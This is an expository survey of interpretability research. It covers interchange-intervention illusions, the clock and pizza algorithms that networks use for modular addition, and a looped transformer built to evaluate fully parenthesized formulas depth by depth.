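The circuit for (a AND b) OR c shows how this can happen. Because the activations are different for each of the eight inputs, a complex enough map can identify the input, calculate a AND b and store the result in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the map's inverse can return activations that produce the output the circuit predicts. The map would then be computing a AND b, and the network might never do so.

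Experiments showed that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then chooses one. With a complex map, a model with random weights reached almost perfect interchange intervention accuracy even though it couldn't do the task. The largest model they tested began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the complex map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training.

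The proof shows that a perfect map exists, but not that researchers will always find it. On another task, which involves comparing two pairs of vectors, one proposed algorithm scored near 50 percent with every type of map. Further experiments suggested that even the complex map was too small for that algorithm.

Researchers can avoid some meaningless matches by allowing only linear maps, which include rotations. In the language experiments, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. But this restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant values linearly, and there is evidence that they don't always do so. A gate whose value is encoded nonlinearly would appear to be missing.

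Researchers could also allow more complex maps and report how the score rises with the map's complexity. If a simple map works well, the network, rather than the map, is probably doing most of the computation. However, Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is acceptable, and researchers never settled the same question about probes.

Researchers can also test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. The learned map scored poorly when the training and test sentences contained different names, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of finding a general step in the network. For a target circuit, researchers could fit the map on some combinations of inputs and test it on others. A map that fails this test gives little evidence that the network computes the circuit, even if it scores well on familiar inputs.

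### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear transformations does not completely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can connect two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when researchers move the activations along it. The network may never use the first direction to control the second.

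They illustrate this with a language model that chooses between singular and plural verbs. Suppose we add a unit with no outgoing connections whose activation, g, shows whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, with g = −2 for "man" and g = 2 for "woman". A second value, v, controls the verb, which is singular if v is negative and plural if positive. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so v = −1 for both.

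Now we use g + v and g − v as coordinates, and swap only g + v. The base "man" has a sum of −3 and a difference of −1, and the source "woman" has a sum of 1. After the swap, the sum is 1 and the difference is still −1, so g = 0 and v = 1, and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model makes verbs plural after feminine subjects, although the gender unit has no effect on anything in the model.

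Sutter and colleagues found a case that could mislead researchers in practice. Llama 3.1 8B gets more than 99 percent of two-digit additions right, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes a carry from the units column. Researchers can test this with 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, as the base and 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, as the source. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the model's answer from 91 to 81.

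Rotations alone did not align the model's activations with the carry from the units column. A slightly more flexible linear map did, and swapping activations through it usually had the predicted effect. But the direction that separated additions with a carry from those without was perpendicular to the direction that raised or lowered the answer by ten. For a feature that the model really uses, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, one direction could both separate the cases and change the output. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry from the units should never do.

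They then removed both of the map's directions from the activations. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, so its addition hardly depended on them. This is good evidence against the proposed carry, but not conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing one. Disabling single heads in the small adders also had little effect, although the heads mattered as a group. The Llama model might also encode a genuine carry elsewhere in a form that linear maps cannot find.

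Researchers disagree about when such a swap is misleading. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that relies on a normally inactive direction. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that genuine features can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that a feature is false. Checking whether swapped activations look normal can help, but it won't catch every parasite feature, because a swap can produce activations that are normal for some inputs but not for the ones in the test.

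## When a network computes the function by a different circuit

Quirke and colleagues studied small adders that compute carries much as a carry-lookahead circuit does. Networks trained on modular addition also give correct answers, but their internal steps look nothing like those of the obvious target circuit.

Modular addition takes two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Clocks add hours this way, with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The obvious target circuit adds the two numbers, checks whether the sum is at least p, and subtracts p if it is. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the sum is 9, which is at least 7, so the circuit subtracts 7 and returns 2.

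### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon fitted the training problems but did badly on the test problems until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. The high test accuracy shows that the network was not just storing answers, because it had never been given the answers to the test problems.

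The weights showed that the network turns each number into an angle. It places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is called the frequency. The point's coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then combines the two points using the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

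Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the answer with the highest score. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The table shows both circuits for 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1 for the angles.

| Step | Add and take the remainder | Add angles |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the inputs | 5 and 4 | (−0.223, −0.975) and (−0.901, −0.434) |
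| Multiply coordinates | None | 0.200, 0.423, 0.878, 0.097 |
| Combine the inputs | 9 | (−0.223, 0.975) |
| Compare with 7 | 1 | None |
| Score the answers 0 to 6 | None | −0.223, 0.623, 1, 0.623, −0.223, −0.901, −0.901 |
| Answer | 2 | 2 |

The angle circuit never computes 9 or checks whether the sum has reached 7. It doesn't need to, because nine sevenths of a turn and two sevenths of a turn end at the same point. The sum 2 + 0 also ends at (−0.223, 0.975), so a step that receives only this point cannot distinguish a sum of 9 from a sum of 2, which are different intermediate values in the target circuit.

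With p = 113, a single frequency separates the answers poorly, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998 and the correct one scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined therefore used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but when we add the scores at all five frequencies with equal weights, it gets only 1.4, while the correct answer gets 5.

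To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the loss much higher, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent. The feed-forward layer affects the answer through ten directions in its activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. These results are strong evidence that the network relies on the angles, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies the coordinates, which became the main point of dispute.

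### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the clock and describes a second one, the pizza. It compares two kinds of one-layer transformer that add modulo 59. One has ordinary attention, which can multiply values derived from the two inputs. The other has constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so cannot multiply those values.

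The pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies inside the circle, and its distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For a given answer, all the averages lie on one line through the center, but they can be on either side of it. The network must therefore treat opposite points alike, as if each answer had two opposite slices of a pizza. Absolute values can do this, and ReLU units can compute them easily. In a simple version, if the average is (x, y), the network computes

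α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

and gives each answer c the score α cos(wc) + β sin(wc). The table applies this to three sums that equal 2 modulo 7.

| Sum | Average of the two points | Distance from the center | Score for 2 | Best wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | (−0.56, −0.70) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 2 + 0 | (0.39, 0.49) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| 6 + 3 | (−0.14, −0.17) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

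The clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.62 for all three sums. The pizza's scores shrink as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, because their average moves toward the center. We can therefore use the output scores to tell the two methods apart, even when both networks always choose the correct answer.

Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, on a scale where values near 0 indicate the pizza algorithm. The constant-attention model scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each input's vector. The two responses are the same in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the inputs, but generally differ in the clock algorithm. The similarity between them was 99 percent for the constant-attention model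 and 33 percent for the ordinary one.

When the constant-attention model was reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its scores, but the clock formula still explained 75 percent. Someone who had tested only the clock formula might have concluded that the model was computing an imperfect version of the clock. With one circle, the model answered 33 percent of problems correctly, failing where the two inputs were nearly opposite on the circle. With three circles, it answered 91 percent correctly, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

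Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Stronger attention made networks more likely to learn clocks instead of pizzas, and wider networks needed stronger attention before clocks became more common. Some networks may use a clock at one frequency and a pizza at another.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 percent of those with two to four layers, had nearly perfect circles in their input vectors. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left analyzing these to future work. Their standard for a circle was strict, so some of the excluded networks may still have used angles, but less precisely.

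Finding a circle is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, found that the input vectors of a 48-layer transformer form a ring when it learns subtraction modulo 97, which fits the clock and pizza algorithms equally well. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) studies a network that generates an image of the answer. It argues that periodic values alone are not sufficient evidence, and that the network should also contain products of one factor from *a* and one from *b*. It finds such products in the feed-forward layer.

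### One algorithm or two?

Whether the clock and the pizza are different algorithms depends partly on the level of detail used to describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem breaks a problem into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after dividing by 7 and 13 determine any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

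A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors for the network to use. But a unit that follows a wave of one frequency still responds only to a set of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. Units of different frequencies narrow the answer down differently, and the correct answer is the one consistent with all of them.

They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, their formula implies that six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90 percent chance of making the correct answer score more than 0.6 above every other. That is close to the five Nanda and colleagues found. In experiments with several designs and one to four layers, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended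 to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

This account covers many networks because it leaves out how they combine the inputs. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures. The clock and the pizza are the same algorithm at this level, but they are different circuits at the level of individual multiplications and absolute values.

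Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock occurs naturally at all. They examine the value that each first-layer unit receives before ReLU, which is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where the phases φ and ψ are constants for that unit. If the two phases are equal in every unit, the values for all pairs of inputs form the pizza's disc. If the phases are independent, the values form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the two inputs' angles separate. They prove that the clock's circle can't arise at this stage if the phases have either pattern.

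They then downloaded one of the clock models published by Zhong and colleagues. For one of its frequencies, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variance in these values, and the values formed the same disc as in a pizza model. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, phases had almost the same distribution under ordinary and constant attention.

These results are good evidence that the first-layer representations are much more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, but they don't show that the whole computation is the same. Nanda and colleagues found the products of cosines and sines in activations after ReLU, so a network could have a disc before ReLU and still produce those products afterward. The published clock and pizza models also differ on the measures that Zhong and colleagues used. Both unifying papers come from largely the same group, so they are not independent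 confirmations.

No one in this dispute claims that the networks add the numbers and subtract p. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, hoped that restricting weights to −1 and 1 would lead networks to learn a simpler, discrete method. The networks still developed periodic activations with a few main frequencies, but Li calls the evidence about their exact algorithm inconclusive. The layers that convert numbers to vectors and vectors to answers kept ordinary weights, so the networks could still represent angles precisely.

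Networks that use the same algorithm can carry it out with different subnetworks. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random initial weights determine which frequencies a network adopts. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed the number of units involved by changing the training method. In a 256-unit layer of a network that adds modulo 31, ordinary training concentrated the computation in the equivalent of about 154 units. Giving every unit's gradient the same size spread it over the equivalent of about 254. Both networks used the same kind of angle computation, but the second had lower test accuracy (97.6 percent, compared with 99.8).

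### Can tests single out one circuit?

A network with two hidden units is small enough that we can check every interpretation of its units. In the XOR network described earlier, which outputs p − 2q, the unit q computes AND and the unit p counts the ones in the input. If researchers can choose which of p's activations count as a 1, p can represent any of three gates.

| Reading of p | Activations that count as 1 | Do the two gates determine the output on normal inputs? | Are the predictions right after every swap? |
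|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 and 2 | Yes | Yes |
| XOR | 1 | Yes | No |
| AND | 2 | No | No |

If a high activation may also stand for 0, there are 12 ways to label the two units. Eight of them determine the output on all four normal inputs, and interchange interventions eliminate four of those. For example, we can run the network on 0, 0 and replace p with 2, its value on the input 1, 1. The output is 2, which we count as 1 because it is above ½. The OR reading predicts 1, but the XOR reading predicts 0. The four remaining labelings all describe the textbook's circuit and differ only in which activations stand for 1.

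Interventions don't always narrow the choice this far. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively in two ways.

First they looked for subnetworks that compute XOR on their own, and for ways to read the units of each subnetwork as logic gates. Many different subnetworks made no errors, and each had several valid readings. Then they started from two candidate circuits and searched every group of units for activations that could represent the intermediate gates. Both candidates achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in more than one part of the network. The tests therefore rejected neither candidate and didn't establish where either was located.

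XOR has only four inputs, so each gate can be tested on only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and different circuits can easily agree on all of them. Addition modulo 113 has about 163 million pairs, which rule out far more candidates, but nobody can list all the candidates for a network of that size. Méloux and colleagues showed that passing every test doesn't make an explanation unique, but not how often larger networks have several equally good explanations.

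### Which circuit counts as the right one?

On one view, a network that does not match the target circuit has not learned the algorithm, even if its answers are correct, because the circuit specifies the steps as well as the function. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied would then count as having learned modular addition, but not the method of adding and taking the remainder.

On the opposing view, any circuit that is correct on every input is acceptable, and a specification should describe a class of circuits instead of just one. If correctness is the only requirement, this class includes even a lookup table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113, which few people would call an algorithm for addition. A limit on size would exclude the table but still allow the clock and pizza algorithms. The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem describes a narrower class, in which every circuit uses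 a few frequencies, but the choice of frequencies and the details of the arithmetic can vary.

Ito and colleagues are closer to this second view, since their definition of algorithmic generalization depends only on a network's answers. But the distinction still matters if a network factorizes an expression such as x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 + x2x4 before evaluating it, which they note is possible. Factorizing would be legitimate, but the size and depth of the written expression would no longer measure how much computation the network has to do.

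Testing the network on new problems could reveal this. The expression x1x3 + x1x4 + x2x3 + x2x5 has the same number of gates and the same depth as the first expression, but it can't be factored into a product of two sums. A network that follows the written circuit should perform about equally well on both. One that relies on factoring might do much worse on the second, which would surprise a researcher who assumed it followed the written circuit.

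Predicting behavior therefore requires knowing the circuit the network uses, which may not be the target. This is true even when every answer is correct, because someone may later compress or retrain the network. A pizza network that loses some of its circles fails first on inputs that are nearly opposite, while a clock network's errors don't depend on the difference between the inputs in this way. The number of units the circuit uses also matters. Sager and colleagues found that networks that spread the computation over many units tolerated losing units better, while those that concentrated it in a few adapted about twice as fast from addition to subtraction.

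Verification supports the second view. For addition modulo 113, testing all 12,769 inputs shows whether the network computes the function, without a circuit. When there are too many inputs to test, a proof can use any correct circuit, as long as the network provably follows it closely enough. In the single-frequency clock for p = 7, the correct answer scores at least 0.376 higher than any other, so a network whose scores are all within 0.18 of the clock's must choose the correct answer. The proof doesn't need the network to compute 9 and then subtract 7.

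Explaining the network requires more, because a correct circuit that the network doesn't follow doesn't show how the network reaches its answers. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people could accept several explanations if each lets them predict or change the network's behavior. People who want a single explanation would need stricter criteria or several complementary kinds of evidence. In either case, the target circuit is only a hypothesis, and rejecting it can be informative, as it was for modular addition.

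A network has to match the target circuit, not just its outputs, when people need particular intermediate values, for example to check a calculation step by step. The clock method can't supply the sum before the remainder is taken, even when its answers are correct.

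## A small transformer that evaluates formulas of any depth

People who need a network to follow a particular circuit can build part of the procedure into the network's design. Ito and colleagues did this in their September 1, 2026 paper. They specified a procedure for evaluating written formulas, chose weights that make a transformer carry it out, and then trained the same design from random weights. A precursor, *Specifying exact circuit algorithms in universal transformers*, had set the weights without training and left learning to future work.

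The result is a looped transformer, also called a universal transformer, with a single layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also uses a looped transformer. Each pass replaces the most deeply nested parts of the formula with their values. For example, ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes (1 AND 1), and then 1.

### One pass, step by step

The formula has 12 tokens. The network represents each token as a vector of seven numbers, one for each vocabulary symbol, with a 1 for the token's own symbol and 0 for the other six.

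First, the network finds the deepest subexpressions by counting parentheses. An opening parenthesis counts as 1, a closing one as −1 and anything else as 0. The network keeps a running total from the left, and another from the right with the signs reversed. It then marks every position where either total reaches the highest value in the whole formula, which is 2 here.

| Position | Token | Count from left | Count from right | Group | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
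|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | None | ( | Empty |
| 2 | ( | 2 | 1 | 1 | Empty | Empty |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Empty | Empty |
| 4 | OR | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Empty |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Empty | Empty |
| 6 | ) | 1 | 2 | 1 | Empty | Empty |
| 7 | AND | 1 | 1 | None | AND | 1 |
| 8 | ( | 2 | 1 | 2 | Empty | Empty |
| 9 | NOT | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Empty |
| 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Empty | Empty |
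| 11 | ) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Empty | Empty |
| 12 | ) | 0 | 1 | None | ) | Empty |

The count from the left has already dropped at a closing parenthesis, so the network must use the count from the right to mark that parenthesis. Ito and colleagues call the list of marked positions a reduction mask.

Next, the network splits the mask into groups by numbering each unbroken run of marked positions. The unmarked AND at position 7 separates (1 OR 0) from (NOT 0), so the network can evaluate both in the same pass.

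Attention then works inside each group separately. An operator has a score of 1 with itself and with each bit in its group, and every other pair of tokens has a score of 0. The network uses these scores directly as weights, which ordinary attention does not do, so each operator receives the sum of its own vector and its bits' vectors instead of an average. With the symbols in the order (, ), 1, 0, AND, OR, NOT, the vector at the OR position becomes (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0), which means one 1, one 0 and one OR. The vector at the NOT position becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1).

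A small network looks up the value for each of these vectors. It needs only eight entries, three each for AND and OR and two for NOT, because the sum doesn't record the order of the bits. Ito and colleagues trained this part of their otherwise hand-built model on the eight entries, although a fixed table would also work. The lookup returns the token 1 for both groups and an empty (all-zero) vector for the other positions in them.

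Finally, a gated update writes these results into the marked positions and leaves the others unchanged. Apart from empty positions, the sequence is now (1 AND 1). In the second pass, the highest count is 1 and the mask covers all 12 positions. AND collects two 1s and the lookup returns 1. No parentheses remain now, so every count is 0 and the network stops.

### Why d passes are enough

The correctness proof shows that each pass preserves the formula's value and reduces its depth by exactly one. A deepest pair of parentheses contains no other pair, so it holds one operator and its operands, and the lookup table has an entry for every such combination. Replacing a subexpression with its value doesn't change the formula's value. The pass removes every gate at the deepest level and leaves the others in place, so the depth falls by one. A formula of any depth d therefore becomes a single bit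 after d passes.

The network doesn't always compute a gate as soon as its inputs are ready. In ((NOT 0) OR ((1 AND 1) AND 0)), the first pass computes only 1 AND 1, because NOT 0 is nested one level less deeply. The second pass computes NOT 0 and 1 AND 0, and the third computes the OR. The circuit allows this order and others.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't evaluate formulas of every length, so the number of passes has to grow with the formula. *Circuit Complexity Bounds for RoPE-based Transformer Architecture* (2024) notes that evaluating arithmetic formulas is NC1-complete, as is evaluating Boolean formulas. But the number of passes can be smaller than the depth. This network takes 1,023 passes to evaluate a chain of 1,023 AND and OR gates, whereas the padded looped transformers that Svete and colleagues analyzed need a number of passes proportional to the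 logarithm of the formula's length.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) had already shown that transformers can evaluate threshold circuits of depth d with 2d layers, two for each level of the circuit, much as London and Kanade's later construction does. In the 2022 paper, the input lists each gate's connections explicitly, so several gates can use the same result. Ito and colleagues' network instead works out the connections from the parentheses.

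### Cost

Counting, grouping and looking up values take O(n) steps per pass for a formula of n tokens. Attention also takes O(n) steps if each group processes only its own tokens, because the groups don't overlap. The total for d passes is O(n·d). Every level of nesting adds at least two parentheses and an operator, so d is at most n/3 and the total is O(n²).

Ito and colleagues estimate attention at O(kn) per pass, where k is the number of groups. They treat this as O(n) because k was small compared with n in their formulas. But in a balanced formula of two-input gates, the first pass has about n/8 groups, so a program that goes over the whole sequence for every group would take steps proportional to n². Their lower figure of O(n log n) for balanced formulas requires restricting each group to its own tokens.

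They also report that depth grew roughly as the logarithm of length in their experiments. This is a property of the random formulas they generated, and it is only approximate, since the average length of the arithmetic formulas increased about ninefold between depths 10 and 20 but about fivefold between depths 20 and 30.

### Training on one and two levels

The experiments covered Boolean logic, addition and multiplication modulo 10, and ListOps, a benchmark of nested operations on digits. ListOps has operators for the maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo 10. For example, (MAX (MIN 8 3 5) (SM 4 7 6)) reduces to (MAX 3 7), which is 7.

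The models differ only in the size of the vocabulary and the lookup network. The first three rows of the table show how their parameters divide among the parts.

| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic modulo 10 | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs for counting parentheses | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Attention weights | 56 | 84 | 160 |
| Lookup network | 217 | 826 | 4,240 |
| Total parameters | 280 | 924 | 4,416 |
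| Random starts that converged | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy at depths 3 to 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Longest test formula, in tokens | 7,441 | 18,085 | 41,389 |

Ito and colleagues trained every part in the first three rows from random values, using only formulas of depth 1 and 2. Each round of training began with depth 1 alone, then used both depths together. The data included every formula of depth 1 (ten for Boolean logic, 200 for arithmetic and 4,400 for ListOps) and every formula of depth 2 for Boolean logic and arithmetic. ListOps has too many depth-2 formulas to list, so the researchers drew 8,800 new ones at random in each round.

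The network rounds each sign to −1, 0 or 1 and each attention weight to 0 or 1. Gradient descent can't work through rounding directly, because a tiny change in a number usually doesn't change its rounded value. The researchers therefore calculated the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, which is called a straight-through estimator. In the runs that converged, the model eventually jumped to an exact solution with zero loss. A smoother alternative to rounding, Gumbel-Softmax, made training much less stable.

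The loss depends only on the output after the last pass, so the training data don't include correct values for the inner gates of a depth-2 formula. But a depth-1 formula has only one gate, and its answer is that gate's value. The depth-1 formulas therefore supply the correct result of every operation, which removes the difficulty that gradient descent has with long parities.

All 100 answers at each depth from 3 to 30 were correct, and the number of passes always matched the depth. The researchers stopped at depth 30 because longer inputs would have needed too much memory. The deepest test formulas were much smaller than a full, balanced formula of depth 30, which has more than a billion inputs. The arithmetic formulas at that depth averaged 8,509 tokens, or about 2,100 operations.

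### Do the trained networks follow the circuit?

The proof covers the hand-built weights. Training recovered the same signs for the parentheses, but the attention weights often differed. Different weights can have the same effect. For instance, an operator could collect each bit with a weight of 2, and the lookup network could learn to read the doubled counts.

The proof would extend to a trained network if a short check confirmed that the signs are right, that an empty position stays empty, and that every formula of depth 1 leaves the correct token at the operator and nothing anywhere else. The mask isolates each group, and attention ignores both empty positions and the distance between tokens. The network therefore processes a gate inside a long formula exactly as it would a formula of depth 1 on its own. Zero loss on all formulas of depth 1 establishes most of what the check must confirm,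 and is better evidence about depth 31 than the test scores, which stop at depth 30.

The same reasoning shows that the network computes the function by the specified steps. Because it must turn (1 OR 0) into the token 1 when that is the whole input, it must also do so inside a larger formula. The gate's value appears as an ordinary token at the operator's position, so researchers can read it without a probe or a learned alignment. If we replaced the 1 at the OR position with a 0 after the first pass, the second pass would compute 0 AND 1 and output 0, as the target circuit would if its OR gate output 0.

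### What standard designs learned from the same data

To test whether fully parenthesized formulas are easy for any looped transformer, Ito and colleagues trained standard looped transformers, with ordinary attention weights, on the same data for the same number of rounds. They tried three positional encodings, which are methods of giving a transformer each token's position. The baselines could not stop by themselves, so the researchers supplied the correct number of passes. The table gives the baselines' accuracy on Boolean formulas, where guessing 0 or 1 at random scores 50 percent.

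| Positional encoding | Starts that fitted the training depths | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 5 of 5 | 100% | 55% | 48% |
| RoPE | 5 of 5 | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| FIRE | 3 of 5 | 100% | 61% | 44% |

The baselines were close to chance at depth 3, one level beyond their training data. The score of 12 percent is too low for random guessing between two bits, so the baseline may have produced tokens that aren't bits, or answers that were consistently wrong.

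These results support only the conclusion that standard looped transformers didn't learn a general step from formulas of depth 1 and 2 alone. On arithmetic and ListOps, only one training run in five fitted the training data for each encoding, and the others ended before the model had finished learning. Ito and colleagues therefore don't claim that the standard design can't fit these tasks. They also used matched training settings for both designs, and settings that suit a 280-parameter network may not suit a standard transformer.

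The narrow range of depths probably matters most. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) used training lengths from 1 to 19 for most tasks and set the number of passes equal to the length, so the same weights had to give correct answers after many different numbers of passes. The networks used no positional encoding and received the original input again at every pass. After training on parities of up to 20 bits, they were nearly perfect on parities of more than 40 bits.

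Even a network trained on more lengths may have a limit on how far it generalizes. For graph connectivity, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) gives guarantees on how far a trained looped transformer can go beyond its training depth, and on when extra passes start to do harm. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) investigates why such networks fail at extreme lengths, and whether success at moderate lengths means that they repeat a step faithful to the algorithm. Small errors can build up from pass to pass when a network stores values as continuous numbers. Ito and colleagues' design prevents this by rounding every result to an exact token.

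The paper also compares the transformer with CRvNN, a recursive network that learns in what order to combine neighboring tokens. After the same training on ListOps, CRvNN's accuracy was 96 percent at depth 2, 67 percent at depth 3 and 17 percent at depth 10. It has 521,611 parameters, about 118 times as many as the ListOps transformer, although the paper gives the ratio as roughly 500. CRvNN does much better with more varied training. In *Modeling Hierarchical Structures with Continuous Recursive Neural Networks* (2021), CRvNN trained on ListOps inputs of up to 100 tokens and scored between 96 and 99 percent on inputs of 200 to 1,000 tokens.

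### What was built in

Much of the algorithm is part of the design, so training has relatively little left to find.

| Step | Fixed in advance | Set by training |
|---|---|---|
| Find the deepest subexpressions | Counting in both directions, taking the maximum, splitting the mask into groups | Which tokens count as 1, −1 or 0 |
| Gather operands | Attention stays within a group and copies tokens unchanged | Which kinds of token send information to which |
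| Compute the value | Rounding the result to an exact token | The lookup table |
| Continue or stop | Keeping unmarked tokens, stopping when no parentheses remain | Nothing |

The Boolean model has seven signs with three possible values each, or 2,187 combinations, and training has to find one that works. Training doesn't have to discover that counting parentheses is useful or that the deepest subexpressions should be evaluated first. It covers every operation on every possible set of operands, so the lookup table has no new operations to generalize to.

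The training data also include two hints: the formula's depth, which sets the number of passes, and the position of the outermost operator, where the answer should appear. All other positions must end up empty. Neither hint is necessary after training, because the network stops by itself and only one position still contains a token.

The experiments show that gradient descent can fill in the missing parts of a mostly specified algorithm and that the result is then exact, but not that a transformer would discover circuit evaluation by itself. Ito and colleagues describe their design as maximally constrained, giving up flexibility for exactness.

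An earlier design left more to training. In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) gave a transformer shared weights, a gate that can learn when to leave a position unchanged, and attention biased toward the nearest match. They did not specify which subexpressions were ready to evaluate. They trained the network on formulas of depth up to 5, and it came close to perfect accuracy at depths 7 and 8.

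| Task | Ordinary transformer | Neural Data Router |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo 10 | 47% | 98% |
| ListOps | 74% | 99% |

The network's attention on one ListOps example looked much like circuit evaluation. Once operands were available, they attended to their operator, and the network processed two independent subexpressions at the same time. This isn't proof, because attention patterns don't determine what a network computes, and the tests went only three levels deeper than the training data. Ito and colleagues cite this design but did not include it in their comparison. Including it would help show how much of their built-in structure is necessary when training includes only depths 1 and 2.

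### Limits of the construction

The network needs parentheses around every operation. In "1 OR 0 AND 0", nothing marks the AND as the part to evaluate first, so the network can't find it by counting brackets. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that their network counts brackets instead of inferring structure. Evaluating formulas without the brackets is a different problem, which their theorems don't cover. They consider natural language harder still.

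Neighboring subexpressions also need a token between them, or the mask would merge them. In Boolean and arithmetic formulas the operator separates them, but ListOps writes the operator first, so one subexpression can directly follow another. The researchers therefore added an empty token after every closing parenthesis.

Because each operator collects an unordered sum, the network can't handle operations such as subtraction, in which the order of the operands matters.

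Each operator can have at most three operands. The maximum of four digits can be rewritten as (MAX (MAX a b) (MAX c d)), but this makes the formula deeper and hides the original operation. Allowing more operands would avoid this but enlarge the lookup table. An operator needs 275 entries for two or three digits and would need 2,992 for up to five, which the ListOps formulas of Csordás and colleagues allow.

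The paper suggests that the construction applies to any domain that can be represented as a circuit, but says that the network does not directly support long addition with carries. Long addition is difficult partly because an adder uses each carry twice, once for a sum digit and once for the next carry, while a formula can use a result only once. The network also returns a single token per formula, so each digit of the sum would need its own formula that recomputes the earlier carries. The network could evaluate those formulas correctly, but whoever wrote them would already have worked out how each carry depends on the digits.
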